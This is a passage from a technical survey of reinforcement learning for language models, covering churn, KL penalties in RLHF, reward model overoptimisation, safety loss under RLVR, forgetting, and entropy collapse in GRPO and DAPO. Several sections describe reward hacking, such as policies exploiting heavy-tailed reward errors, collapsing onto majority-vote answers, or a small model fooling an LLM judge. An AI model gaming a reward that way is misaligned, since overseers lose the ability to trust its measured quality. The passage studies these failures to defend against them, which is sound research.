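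*Mitigating Plasticity Loss in Continual Reinforcement Learning by Reducing Churn* (Tang, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) connects churn with loss of plasticity. As an agent works through a series of tasks, the gradients for different inputs become more alike. An update for one state then changes the outputs for many others, so churn rises as the network loses its ability to learn separate things. An extended version of CHAIN outperformed related methods in most of the 24 sets of changing tasks tested. *Mitigating Plasticity Loss through Architectural Design in Continual Learning* addresses the same problem by adding a fixed pathway to the network beside the one that learns.

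Updating the policy less often is another option. *Approximate Next Policy Sampling* (2026) found that in a small four-room maze, PPO's value network overestimated states the agent rarely visited. The policy got worse in those states and learned to avoid them, so the agent never collected the data that would have corrected the estimates. The paper's method keeps the old policy until the value estimates settle, and found the best policy. But waiting slows learning, and *Improving Policy Exploitation in Online Reinforcement Learning with Instant Retrospect Action* (2026) argues that delayed policy updates make agents slow to use what they already know.

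The findings for and against churn conflict less than they seem to. Schaul and colleagues reduced churn only in the network that chose the actions, while the learning network kept changing as before. Tang and Berseth reduced it in the learning network, where it also corrupts later updates. Their DQN-type agents also kept taking random actions 10% of the time until the end of training, ten times as often as Schaul and colleagues' standard agent, so they depended less on churn for exploration.

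Agents can also explore with only a fraction of the churn that DQN produces. Schaul and colleagues set ε = 0 and had a separate copy of the network choose the actions, refreshing the copy at different intervals. Refreshing it about every 1,000 updates preserved most of the benefit of churn. In another test, a method that widens the gaps between action values cut churn substantially, and the agent still learned without random actions. A direct test would apply CHAIN to agents with ε = 0 and with ε = 0.1 on the same games. If CHAIN hurt only the agents with ε = 0, engineers could safely reduce churn as long as they made the agents explore in some other way.

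### A trust region for old data

CHAIN restrains the policy from one gradient step to the next. Nachum, Norouzi and colleagues (2017), in *Trust-PCL*, had earlier combined a trust region like TRPO's with replay. Their agent maximises

return + τ·entropy − λ·KL(new‖prior).

The prior policy is a slow-moving average of the agent's recent parameters. With an averaging weight of 0.99, for example, it lags by about 100 training steps. Nachum and colleagues add the entropy term to encourage exploration and the KL term to keep training stable and allow a higher learning rate.

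Trust-PCL avoids TRPO's need for fresh data by using an equation that the best policy under its objective satisfies on any path of d steps, whichever policy produced that path. Averaged over the environment's randomness,

V(s₀) = γ^d·V(s_d) + Σ γ^i·[ r_i − (τ + λ)·log π(a_i|s_i) + λ·log π_prior(a_i|s_i) ].

The agent draws paths from the replay buffer, favouring recent ones, and adjusts the policy and value estimates to reduce the squared difference between the two sides. It needs no probability ratios, so long paths do not produce the enormous weights that occur with importance weighting.

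On standard simulated control tasks, Trust-PCL reached higher returns than TRPO with less data, and Nachum and colleagues found the KL term crucial for good and stable results. Trust-PCL does not guarantee that any single update improves the policy, because its equation describes the best policy, not the steps towards it. The agent sets λ automatically from a chosen KL limit, using a formula that assumes a deterministic environment, no discounting and no entropy bonus. The formula worked well in the experiments even though they did not meet these assumptions.

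Recent work on control uses the same two restraints with more flexible policies. In *Scalable Maximum Entropy Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Policies via Adjoint Matching*, Thilges, Celik and colleagues (2026) train a policy that builds each action from random noise in several stages. Such a policy can favour two different actions in the same state, whereas the usual bell-shaped distribution has a single peak. The method uses an automatically tuned entropy bonus and a trust-region penalty. It matched or beat strong alternatives on 63 simulated tasks with fresh data and on seven difficult dog and humanoid tasks with replay.

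Reusing data matters less in a fast simulator, which can generate new data quickly. Smith and colleagues cite an earlier project that trained a four-legged robot on 80 hours of simulated experience in 20 minutes, the same time the A1 needed to learn on the ground. That policy can use only what the robot learned in simulation, while the A1 could learn on mulch or a mattress without anyone modeling those surfaces first.

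## The penalty for leaving the starting model in training from human feedback

No formula captures qualities such as helpfulness, so engineers who want a language model to be helpful have to learn the reward from people. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they start with a model that can already answer requests. People compare pairs of its answers, and a second network, the reward model, learns to give the preferred answer a higher score. It usually assumes that a person prefers answer A to answer B with probability

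1 / (1 + exp(−(R(A) − R(B)))),

so a lead of 1 point means that 73% of people would prefer A. The language model then acts as the policy, and an algorithm such as PPO trains it to write answers that score well.

The reward model learned from answers that the starting model wrote. If the policy moves far from that model, the reward model has to score unfamiliar text, and exploiting its mistakes may become the easiest way to earn reward, a problem known as reward hacking. Engineers therefore penalise the policy for leaving the starting model, which serves as the reference policy. In the form given in *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the policy maximises the average of

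R(answer) − β·KL(π‖π_ref),

where β sets the weight of the penalty. Programs usually charge the penalty on every token and add the reward model's score at the end of the answer.

### Total drift and speed of change

TRPO and PPO measure each change from the policy that collected the latest data, which limits how fast the policy changes but not how far it can move from the starting model. For small changes, the KL divergence grows with the square of the distance, so 100 updates in the same direction, each with a divergence of 0.01, could add up to a divergence of about 100. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, observed this kind of growth when they trained without a penalty, with the divergence from the starting model increasing roughly with the square of the number of training steps.

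Penalizing distance from the fixed starting model limits how far the policy drifts in total. RLHF programs often use both this penalty and a limit on each update, because the advantage estimates are accurate only near the policy that generated the latest answers, and the reward model is accurate only near the starting model.

When a model learns from scratch, there is no starting model worth preserving, so *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) instead penalizes distance from the policy that generated the latest answers. Without this penalty, training collapsed when the only reward came at the end and the method was GRPO, a variant of PPO that scores each answer relative to others to the same question.

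### The best policy under the penalty

The penalised objective has an exact solution. For a single prompt, the policy maximises

Σ π(y)·[ R(y) − β·log( π(y)/π_ref(y) ) ]

over all possible answers y. Define a new policy,

π*(y) = π_ref(y)·exp(R(y)/β) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms gives R(y) = β·log(π*(y)/π_ref(y)) + β·log Z. Substituting this into the objective leaves

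β·log Z − β·KL(π‖π*).

Z does not depend on the policy, and the KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero when π equals π*. The best policy therefore multiplies each answer's original probability by exp(R/β) and rescales.

Suppose the starting model has a 0.9 probability of giving an answer with reward 0 and a 0.1 probability of giving an answer with reward 1. At β = 1, the rewarded answer's weight grows by a factor of 2.7 and its probability rises to 0.23. At β = 0.1, the factor is about 22,000 and the probability rises to 0.9996. The KL divergence from the starting model is 0.07 in the first case and 2.3 in the second.

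An answer that the starting model almost never gives needs a much larger factor to become likely. If its original probability is one in a million, its probability at β = 0.1 is only about 2%, even though its reward is 1 point higher than that of any alternative. An answer with an original probability of zero stays at zero.

### When more reward means worse answers

Gao and colleagues measured what happens as a policy drifts further from its starting model. Because human judgements would have been too expensive, they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on most of these labels. They then trained GPT-3 models against a proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

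The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and then fell, which they call overoptimisation. With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the gold score after reinforcement learning closely followed

d·(a − b·log d),

where a and b are constants fitted to the data. If a were three times b, for example, the gold score would peak at a divergence of about 55 and fall back to its starting level at about 400. Larger proxies had a smaller b, so the gold score fell more slowly. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. A larger policy did not overoptimise sooner: policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same divergence.

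Most of these runs had no KL penalty. When Gao and colleagues added one, the gold score at any given divergence stayed the same, but training settled at a smaller divergence. The penalty thus acted much like stopping an unpenalised run early. It also raised the proxy score at a given divergence, which widened the gap between apparent and true quality. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may be sensitive to the training settings.

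Collecting new comparisons and retraining the reward model should help more. Under simplifying assumptions, the formula predicts that splitting the same total distance d into k rounds, with a new reward model for each, adds b·d·log k to the final gold score. Each round requires new human judgements.

The pattern also appears in methods that train the policy directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula fitted the rate at which GPT-4 preferred the answers from these methods.

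Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, work out how large a KL budget a given number of comparisons can support. In their theoretical model, the rewards of different answers are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ. With M comparisons and a KL budget of K, the average reward can rise by at most

σ·√( 2·min( K, log(1 + 2pM) ) ),

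where p is the share of all answers that suit a given prompt. The limit on data arises because M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, and the best of that many random draws is only about √(2·log 2M) standard deviations above the average. Beyond a budget of roughly log(pM), extra divergence brings no further gain and risks overoptimisation.

The achievable gain therefore grows slowly with more data. With p = 1 and ignoring constants, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the useful budget from 6.4 to 12.6 and the achievable gain by about 40%. Aouad and colleagues tested the relationship over this range, using a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of up to 4 billion parameters. With noise-free labels, the square root of log M explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the best gold score. For the smallest proxy, log M fitted almost equally well.

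However, they picked the answer with the highest proxy score among up to 8,192, or reweighted those answers using the formula for π*, rather than training a policy. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning uses far more KL divergence than picking the best of n answers to get the same improvement, so these budgets don't apply directly to PPO.

### Large rewards at little cost

The penalty works only if exploiting a faulty reward requires a large KL divergence. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved that a policy can exploit the reward without a large KL divergence when the reward's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning extreme errors are rare but not exponentially rare.

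Suppose the starting model gives an answer whose score is too high by more than t with probability 1/t². The error then exceeds 1,000 in one answer in a million. A policy that gives such answers once in a thousand times raises its average score by at least about 1, and its KL divergence from the starting model is only about 0.006. With errors above a million, the same gain requires a divergence of only about 0.00001. As the errors become more extreme, the required divergence approaches zero, so no KL limit rules out this strategy. The policy almost always answers as before, so its true quality hardly improves, however high its average score.

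If the chance of an error above t were e^(−t) instead, errors above 1,000 would be so rare that using them to get the same gain would require a divergence of about 1, and using more extreme errors would not reduce that divergence. With heavy tails, the average of exp(R/β) is infinite for every β, so Z in the formula for the best policy is infinite and no best policy exists.

Kwa and colleagues used two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, to score tens of thousands of random or model-written texts. The scores looked light-tailed, apart from one ambiguous test on random text. They also searched for text that the larger model overrated. A policy that used the best example 1% of the time would gain less than 0.03 points for a KL divergence of about 13. These models therefore did not let a policy earn a very high reward while staying close to the starting model, though later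 ones could. A bounded reward, such as 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, prevents this.

Light-tailed errors alone do not prevent overoptimisation. Kwa and colleagues proved that true quality keeps improving as β shrinks if the errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, but they doubt that real errors are independent. Gao and colleagues found that gold scores fell, which supports this doubt, because the scores would only have risen if the errors had been normally distributed and independent. They attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike those in the reward model's training data.

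Even with bounded rewards, some bad policies receive only a small penalty. In the two-answer example, a policy that always gives the rarer answer has a KL divergence of only 2.3. *ARMOR* (2026) points out that the usual penalty penalizes a policy for writing text that is unlikely under the reference model, but not for abandoning other valid answers. The policy can therefore collapse onto a few shortcuts if the reference model already used them sometimes.

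The penalty is also summed over tokens, so short changes incur little of it. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) analyses training without an answer key, where the reward depends on whether an answer agrees with the majority of the model's own attempts. A model can earn this reward by always ending with the same answer. Changing the few tokens of the final answer incurs a much smaller penalty than changing a long chain of reasoning, so the penalty steers the model towards this exploit. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026) rewarded a 7-billion-parameter model for its own certainty and found that a KL penalty delayed the model's collapse but did not prevent it.

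### Does staying close preserve safety?

Engineers also train language models with reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which uses tasks such as mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answer. Training a model on harmless tasks can still weaken its refusals of dangerous requests. In *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, Cho, Song and colleagues (2025) derived limits on this loss of safety under a KL penalty.

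Their theory assumes that a model first picks one of a finite number of paths, or patterns of answering. For a given prompt, each path has a fixed probability g of a correct answer and a fixed probability s of a safe one. It also assumes that training reaches the exact optimum, so each path's probability is multiplied by w = exp(g/β). The overall probability of a safe answer then changes by at most

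|Cov(s, w)| / average of w,

where the covariance and the average are taken over the starting model's paths. If correctness and safety are statistically independent, the covariance is zero and safety does not change.

In the two-answer example, suppose the rarer answer is correct but always unsafe, and the common one is wrong but always safe. The probability of a safe answer starts at 0.9 and falls to 0.77 at β = 1 and to 0.0004 at β = 0.1. The covariance formula gives exactly these falls, 0.13 and 0.90, but using it requires knowing how safe each path is.

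Cho and colleagues therefore give a worst-case bound that needs only the two policies' probabilities:

√( Σ π*(y)²/π_ref(y) − 1 ).

This bound is about 0.44 at β = 1 and about 3 at β = 0.1. A probability cannot change by more than 1, so the bound is uninformative at β = 0.1. In their training runs, Cho and colleagues set β to 0.0001 for a 7-billion-parameter model and 0.001 for a 32-billion-parameter model. At the optimum, a correct path's weight would then grow by a factor of at least e^1000 relative to a wrong one's, so the penalty would restrain very little. If safety survives such training, it must be because correctness and safety are nearly independent, or because training stops well before the optimum.

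One study compared six RLVR models with their starting models on five sets of harmful requests, from hate speech to physical dangers. One automatic judge scored harmfulness from 0 to 4, and another classified each answer as harmful or not. On average, RLVR lowered the score by 0.02 and the share of harmful answers by 3 percentage points. For two models that other groups had trained to imitate worked solutions, the score rose by 0.83 and the share by 25 percentage points.

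The averages combine models with different results. On the largest test, which had 1,000 requests, the share of harmful answers fell from 63% to 53% and 38% for two models trained from the same mathematics model. It rose for the other four. Most of these increases were within the margin of error, but the 32-billion-parameter model's increase from 9.9% to 15.7% is too large to be sampling noise. Cho and colleagues also did not train any model without the penalty for comparison, so the results do not show that the penalty preserved safety.

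In *Beyond Average Safety*, Entesari and Fazlyab (2026) address the problem with averages in supervised fine-tuning by directly limiting the share of prompts on which safety gets much worse. In their main experiments, they aim for safety to worsen by more than a set amount on at most 5% of the safety examples. The constraint is exact only when computed on all the examples, but in practice they use small batches.

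### Forgetting and distance from the starting model

A model can also lose abilities unrelated to safety when it learns a new task. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) found that they could predict this forgetting from the KL divergence between the starting model and the trained one, measured on the new task.

Researchers trained a 3-billion-parameter language model on mathematics, chemistry questions and the use of software tools, and a robot-control model on picking up a can. Some runs used supervised fine-tuning and others used GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, without a KL penalty. When the two methods performed equally well on the new task, the models trained by reinforcement learning had forgotten much less and moved less far from the starting model.

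A more controlled test used a small image-recognition problem. The network learned to tell even digits from odd ones, and any even digit counted as a correct label for an even image, so many different policies were perfect. The KL divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in this test, compared with 34% to 58% for measures of how far the network's weights had moved. Supervised training on the perfect labelling closest to the starting model caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning, which suggests that the KL divergence matters more than the training method. For language models, the divergence explained 71% of the variation. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) quotes the 96% figure without making clear that it comes from the small problem.

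Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the advantage of reinforcement learning to its training data. The policy learns from its own answers, so each update shifts probability among answers it already gives. They proved that, in a simplified setting, policy gradient training converges to the perfect policy with the smallest KL divergence from the starting model, even without a penalty on that divergence. They say they do not know why a larger divergence on the new task damages old abilities, or whether the pattern holds for the largest models.

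Later results are mixed:

- *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) fine-tuned models on school mathematics and found that scores for both safety and helpfulness fell as the divergence grew.
- *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) found a moderate link between divergence and forgetting on one dataset and often a negative one on another, with only six training runs behind each correlation.
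- *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (2026) found no link in models trained with GRPO and a KL penalty, possibly because the penalty kept the divergence from growing steadily.
- *Simple Recipe Works* (2026) found that robot-control models forgot little under reinforcement learning, but only when they were large, pretrained and updated through a small set of added parameters.

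Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, offer an explanation for some of the conflict. They trained models that read images and text on a sequence of five recent tasks, including medical questions, navigation and financial charts. Reinforcement learning still caused serious forgetting. GRPO's penalty did not prevent the forgetting, and it slowed learning on the new tasks. The penalty measures how much the policy has changed on prompts from the current task, while forgetting depends on how it has changed on earlier tasks. These changes match only if the tasks are similar.

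If the divergence is measured on the earlier task, it gives a guarantee. Luo and colleagues proved that average performance on that task changes by at most

B·√( H·KL / 2 ),

where B is the range of the reward, H is the maximum answer length in tokens and KL is the average divergence per token. For answers of up to 1,000 tokens and rewards between 0 and 1, a divergence of 0.0001 per token limits the loss to 0.22. Calculating it requires data from the earlier task, which companies may not have kept. Luo and colleagues instead discourage changes to the parameters that moved most during earlier tasks, which substantially reduced forgetting in their tests.

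A stronger penalty may not be the best way to preserve old abilities. *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (2023) found that it only partly reduced forgetting, and that averaging the weights of the starting and trained models gave a much better balance between new and old abilities.

### Removing the penalty for reasoning models

Some developers now train reasoning models, which write long chains of intermediate steps, without a KL penalty. *DAPO* (2025), an open training system, drops it because a model has to change a great deal to learn this style of reasoning. DAPO rewards only the correctness of the final answer, so it has no learned reward model for the policy to exploit. The developers of the GLM-4.5 and Olmo models also dropped the penalty.

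*Unlocking Reasoning Capabilities in LLMs via Reinforcement Learning Exploration* (2025) argues that the penalty also restricts exploration by confining a model to reasoning that the reference could already produce, which limits its performance. The formula for π* supports this for solutions that the reference almost never writes, unless β is very small. But removing the penalty does not guarantee that the model learns these solutions. *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models* (2026) identified problems that models failed to learn even after producing correct solutions. Neither removing the penalty nor loosening PPO's clipping helped.

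The evidence for keeping the penalty comes from tests of abilities outside the training task. In *APO* (2025), a model that reads images and text learned mathematical reasoning faster without the penalty and scored higher at most stages of training, but it consistently did better on general tests with the penalty. By contrast, *Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting in Visual Continual Learning with Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that removing the penalty made little difference to how much models retained over a series of image tasks.

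Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) warn in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that dropping the penalty risks reward hacking when the reward comes from a learned model or from another language model acting as a judge. In one of their runs, a small model learned to fool such a judge on school mathematics even though the judge had the correct answers, and the small model's true accuracy collapsed.

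Their alternative penalises the squared length of the policy gradient. They argue that a hacked reward is often a narrow peak, where a small change to the answer loses the reward, and that the penalty steers training towards flatter regions. It prevented the hacking in the judged mathematics task and outperformed a KL penalty in their other experiments. Their theory assumes continuous actions, which language models do not have, and does not rule out a reward that is wrong over a broad, flat region.

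### Moving the reference

Another option is to keep the penalty but update the reference. As the policy improves, its divergence from a fixed reference builds up until the penalty outweighs the reward. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, reports that standard RLVR training stalls after a few hundred steps for this reason. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) periodically replaces the reference with a recent copy of the policy and restarts the optimiser. It finds that the penalty helps keep training stable and the policy's choices varied, and that the resets let training continue longer. Ackermann and colleagues found that resets also led the policy to regions where the reward model was more accurate.

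Resets remove the limit on total drift. If each of ten stages allows a KL divergence of 5 and all of them move the policy in the same direction, the final divergence from the original model could be about 500. The penalty then limits only how fast the policy changes, as a trust region does, though over longer periods. If a reward model was trained only on the original model's answers, its scores may no longer be reliable for a policy that has drifted that far.

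Ma, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning with an Online Refiner*, keep the starting model but use it to correct only the obvious faults in each of the policy's answers. The policy then learns to imitate the corrected answer if it earns a higher reward. The starting model leaves sound answers unchanged, so the policy can move far from it as long as its answers remain coherent.

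They compared this method with a fixed KL penalty and with no restraint, training a 3-billion-parameter model on dialogue and programming. Under the fixed penalty, the reward levelled off early. Without restraint, it rose and then collapsed. With the editor, it kept rising while the divergence grew. In a separate test with a smaller programming model, adding the editor to DAPO raised the average score on four benchmarks by 31%. The starting model must generate an extra answer for every one it checks, and the method can correct only faults that the starting model can detect.

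## Loss of exploration in reasoning models

Training on problems with checkable answers often stalls, even without a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Within a few hundred updates, the model may give almost the same answer every time it tries a given problem, which leaves it little new to learn from.

### Eight answers to one problem

A common training method for such problems is group relative policy optimization (GRPO). PPO normally trains a second network to estimate the value of each state. GRPO does without one by having the model answer each problem several times and comparing the results. The advantage of answer i is

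Â_i = (R_i − mean reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards).

Suppose the model writes eight answers, two of them correct, and the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. GRPO then updates the policy with PPO's clipped objective. Every token in an answer gets the same advantage, so the update also reinforces false starts in correct answers and discourages sound steps in wrong ones.

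If only one of the eight answers is correct, its advantage rises to 2.65, so a rare success has more influence on the update. If all eight are correct or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero, so with GRPO the model learns only from problems where its answers differ in correctness.

### How a common answer crowds out a rare one

Training tends to remove these differences, even between answers that are equally good. Suppose a model solves a problem by a common method 80% of the time, solves it by a rarer method 10% of the time, and gets it wrong the other 10%. Without GRPO's division by the standard deviation, a correct answer has an advantage of 0.1 and a wrong one has an advantage of −0.9.

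*The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) analyzes what a policy gradient step does in such cases. It assumes that each answer's probability is set by its own adjustable score, called a logit. With learning rate η, a step changes an answer's logit on average by η × probability × advantage. In the example, the logit rises by 0.08η for the common method and by 0.01η for the rarer one, and it falls by 0.09η for the wrong answers. An answer becomes more probable only if its logit rises by more than the average change weighted by probability, which is 0.056η here. The rarer method therefore loses probability, although it is always correct.

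Sampling makes this worse. If a model uses a method in 5% of its answers, a group of eight answers will include that method about a third of the time. At 1%, only 8% of groups include it, and training can reinforce the method only in those groups. The policy concentrates on the methods it already uses most, its entropy falls, and it samples even fewer alternatives, which researchers call entropy collapse.

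Entropy does not fall after every step. Cui and colleagues showed that its change is approximately

−η · Cov( log π, π·A ),

where the covariance is positive if the answers that the model favours also have the higher advantages. In the example, the covariance is 0.04, so entropy falls by 0.04η. If only the rarer method were correct, the covariance would be −0.04 and entropy would rise by the same amount. In a training run with a 7-billion-parameter model, the covariance stayed positive throughout. It was larger on easy problems, where the model's favourite answer is usually right.

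*STARE* (Luo, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reached a similar result for individual tokens. Rewarding a likely token lowers entropy and rewarding an unlikely one raises it, while penalties have the opposite effects. *STARE* proved that these effects cancel on average if a token's advantage is unrelated to its probability. Entropy therefore falls when correct answers contain more of the tokens the model already favours, which fits the positive covariance that Cui and colleagues measured.

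### A predictable ceiling

Cui and colleagues trained 11 models from four families, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, on mathematics and programming, without an entropy bonus or a penalty for diverging from the starting model. On average, 73% of the fall in entropy and 76% of the gain in performance came in the first 200 of 2,400 gradient steps, and more than 93% of each came in the first 800.

The two quantities followed a simple curve,

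R = −a·exp(H) + b,

where R is accuracy on test problems, H is the average entropy per token, and a and b are constants fitted to each model and dataset. Since exp(H) is roughly the number of tokens the model is choosing between, the formula describes a model that trades options for accuracy. With no entropy left, H is 0 and accuracy cannot rise above b − a. If a were 0.2 and b were 0.7, for example, accuracy would be 30% at an entropy of 0.69, 48% at 0.1 and at most 50%. More training would then be almost worthless.

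Cui and colleagues used the curve and the first 36 steps of training to predict the accuracy of Qwen2.5 models over the next 200 steps, with an average error of about one percentage point. Three reinforcement learning algorithms produced the same curve.

A good fit does not prove that lost entropy causes the plateau. In these runs, accuracy rose quickly and entropy fell quickly before both levelled off, so a curve with two free constants could fit well even if something else drove both. Cui and colleagues also caution that the relation may not be universal, because other groups saw different patterns with other models or with off-policy data. The ceiling may therefore apply only to some training methods, so engineers could try to raise it by changing the update.

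### DAPO and the raised upper limit

*DAPO* first trained Qwen2.5-32B on competition mathematics with GRPO, and the model scored 30% on the 2024 AIME, a difficult American school competition. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, had reported 47% with the same base model. During the GRPO run, entropy fell quickly and some groups of answers were nearly identical.

They traced part of the problem to clipping, which limits how much a token's probability can rise in one batch. At the usual setting of ε = 0.2, a token with a probability of 0.01 can rise only to 0.012. For a token at 0.9 the limit is 1.08, and since no probability can exceed 1, clipping doesn't restrict its rise. Clipping therefore holds back an unlikely token that might start a new line of reasoning, but lets the model become nearly certain of a likely one. In their runs, the tokens that reached the upper limit had an average probability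 below 0.2.

DAPO raises the upper limit to 0.28 and keeps the lower one at 0.2. A token with a probability of 0.01 can then rise to 0.0128 in one batch and needs at least 16 batches to reach 0.5, instead of 22. The developers kept the lower limit because loosening it would let the probability of rare tokens fall to zero. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) supports this choice. In its experiments on mathematics, removing the upper limit raised entropy and removing the lower limit reduced it.

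DAPO makes several other changes:

- Dynamic sampling discards problems that the model answered entirely correctly or entirely wrongly, and generates more answers until the batch is full. DAPO uses groups of 16. If a model solves a problem 99% of the time, 85% of such groups are all correct and teach it nothing.
- Original GRPO averages the objective within each answer first, so a token in a 10,000-token answer counts a hundredth as much as one in a 100-token answer. Long answers full of gibberish therefore got little correction per token. DAPO gives every token equal weight.
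- The original setup penalised answers that ran past the length limit, even when the reasoning was sound. The developers first ignored such answers (overlong filtering) and then added a gradual penalty, which grows from 0 at 16,384 tokens to 1 at 20,480.

The developers added the changes one at a time. Each score is an average over 32 attempts at the test.

| Version | AIME 2024 score (%) |
|---|---|
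| GRPO | 30 |
| + overlong filtering | 36 |
| + raised upper limit | 38 |
| + gradual length penalty | 41 |
| + equal weight for every token | 42 |
| + dynamic sampling | 50 |

The final version beat DeepSeek's 47% with half as many training steps. Raising the upper limit stopped the fall in entropy but added only 2 points, while dynamic sampling added 8. These gains may depend on the order in which the changes were added, and 2 points is less than one problem on the 30-problem test. Dynamic sampling also requires more generated answers per update, but the developers report that it hardly affected total training time because the model needed fewer updates.

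The raised limit has an effect only when training takes several gradient steps on each batch, as in DAPO, which takes 16. Luo and colleagues point out that the limit is largely inactive when training uses only fresh data, because the probability ratios stay close to 1.

### Restraining a few tokens

Cui and colleagues act directly on the tokens that reduce entropy most. For each token they compute

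(log-probability − batch average) × (advantage − batch average).

In the first step of one run, the average covariance was 0.003 over all tokens and 5.65 over the top 0.02%. The first method, Clip-Cov, randomly picks 0.02% of the batch's tokens from those with covariances between 1 and 5 and ignores their gradients. The second, KL-Cov, penalises the model for changing the probabilities of the tokens with the highest covariances.

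They compared both methods with plain GRPO and with DAPO's raised limit. The averages in the table cover seven mathematics tests.

| Method | 7B model, average | 32B model, average | 32B model, AIME 2024 | 32B model, AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 38.6 | 45.8 | 21.8 | 16.2 |
| Raised upper limit | 38.8 | 47.2 | 35.6 | 22.3 |
| Clip-Cov | 40.4 | 50.3 | 32.3 | 22.7 |
| KL-Cov | 40.6 | 52.2 | 36.8 | 30.8 |

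When entropy levelled off under plain GRPO, it was still more than ten times higher under KL-Cov. The larger model gained more, perhaps because it had more unused ability to discover. The raised clipping limit alone added almost 14 points on AIME 2024, compared with 2 points in DAPO's own tests with the same base model. Its benefit therefore seems to depend heavily on the rest of the setup. Cui and colleagues found that the raised limit helped early on, but training then became unstable and performance declined.

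*Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (2025) criticises the covariance estimate. The theory compares the possible tokens at one point in an answer, while the practical formula compares each token with the batch average, as if all the tokens came from the same situation. The paper also argues that these methods may over-penalise tokens useful for exploration.

STARE, the method of Luo and colleagues, instead gives extra weight to the most surprising tokens in correct answers when the batch's entropy is below a target, and otherwise uses ordinary GRPO. It kept entropy near the target for more than 5,000 steps with 7-billion-parameter models and more than 1,500 steps with larger ones. Average accuracy on the 2024 and 2025 AIME tests was 4% to 8% higher than with DAPO and other methods.

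### When entropy grows out of control

Luo and colleagues switch off the extra weight at the target because too much entropy is also harmful. If the model spreads its probability over too many tokens, its answers become incoherent, which is called entropy explosion. A fixed entropy bonus, the simplest remedy for collapse, can cause this explosion. In Cui and colleagues' tests, bonus weights of 0.0001 and 0.001 had little effect, and 0.01 made entropy explode. A weight of 0.005 kept entropy stable but did not outperform the other methods.

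*Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) describes five successive attempts to train a 4-billion-parameter model to answer questions with a search tool.

1. Without any control, entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 steps. The model's answers became alike and learning stalled, although nothing crashed.
2. With a large entropy bonus, entropy exploded and the model produced incoherent noise.
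3. A smaller bonus did not keep entropy stable either.
4. DAPO's raised upper limit delayed the collapse without preventing it. Verma warns that a short test of this version would have looked like a success.
5. With Clip-Cov added to the raised limit, entropy swung up and down by decreasing amounts. It drifted from about 0.73 to 0.64 by step 750, without collapsing or exploding.

Verma attributes the bonus's failures to its fixed weight, since the pressure on entropy changes during training. A weight that suits step 50 may be too small at step 200 and too large at step 400. Soft actor-critic avoids this problem by adjusting the weight automatically, and STARE's target serves the same purpose.

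The sequence shows both failures clearly, but is weaker evidence that Clip-Cov improves the model. Verma's summary of the fifth run also lists a reward that depended on correctness first, so Clip-Cov may not explain all of the difference. The run's best score on one trivia set was 66.7%, on about 36 questions. Two later evaluations on 500 questions gave 55.6% and 44.0%.

Verma also trained a 14-billion-parameter model to fix software bugs. In the first version, entropy fell from 0.42 to 0.03 in about 30 steps, and the model's outputs shrank to around four tokens. In the sixth version, entropy stayed steady until step 146, but the model did not learn, apparently because the bugs were so hard that it had almost no successes to reinforce.

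### Why total entropy is a poor guide

Raising the upper clipping limit, as DAPO does, prevents entropy collapse, but *Quantile Advantage Estimation* (2025) reports that DAPO's performance on an 8-billion-parameter model still stalled later in training. Early on, the tokens the model was uncertain about included varied words such as "wait" and "perhaps". In steps 80 to 200, they were mostly stock openings such as "so" and "let". The model still had entropy, but it came from less useful choices.

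In *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, Yu, Li and Wu (2026) tested how well entropy tracks performance. They trained models of 3 and 7 billion parameters with six methods, including GRPO, DAPO, Clip-Cov, KL-Cov and GTPO. The methods' ranking by entropy did not match their ranking by accuracy. GTPO drove entropy almost to zero early in training, yet the smaller model reached 61.0% and the larger 71.0% on a set of 500 mathematics problems, close to GRPO's 63.8% and 71.8%. In the smaller model, Clip-Cov ended with one of the lowest entropies but the highest average accuracy over five tests.

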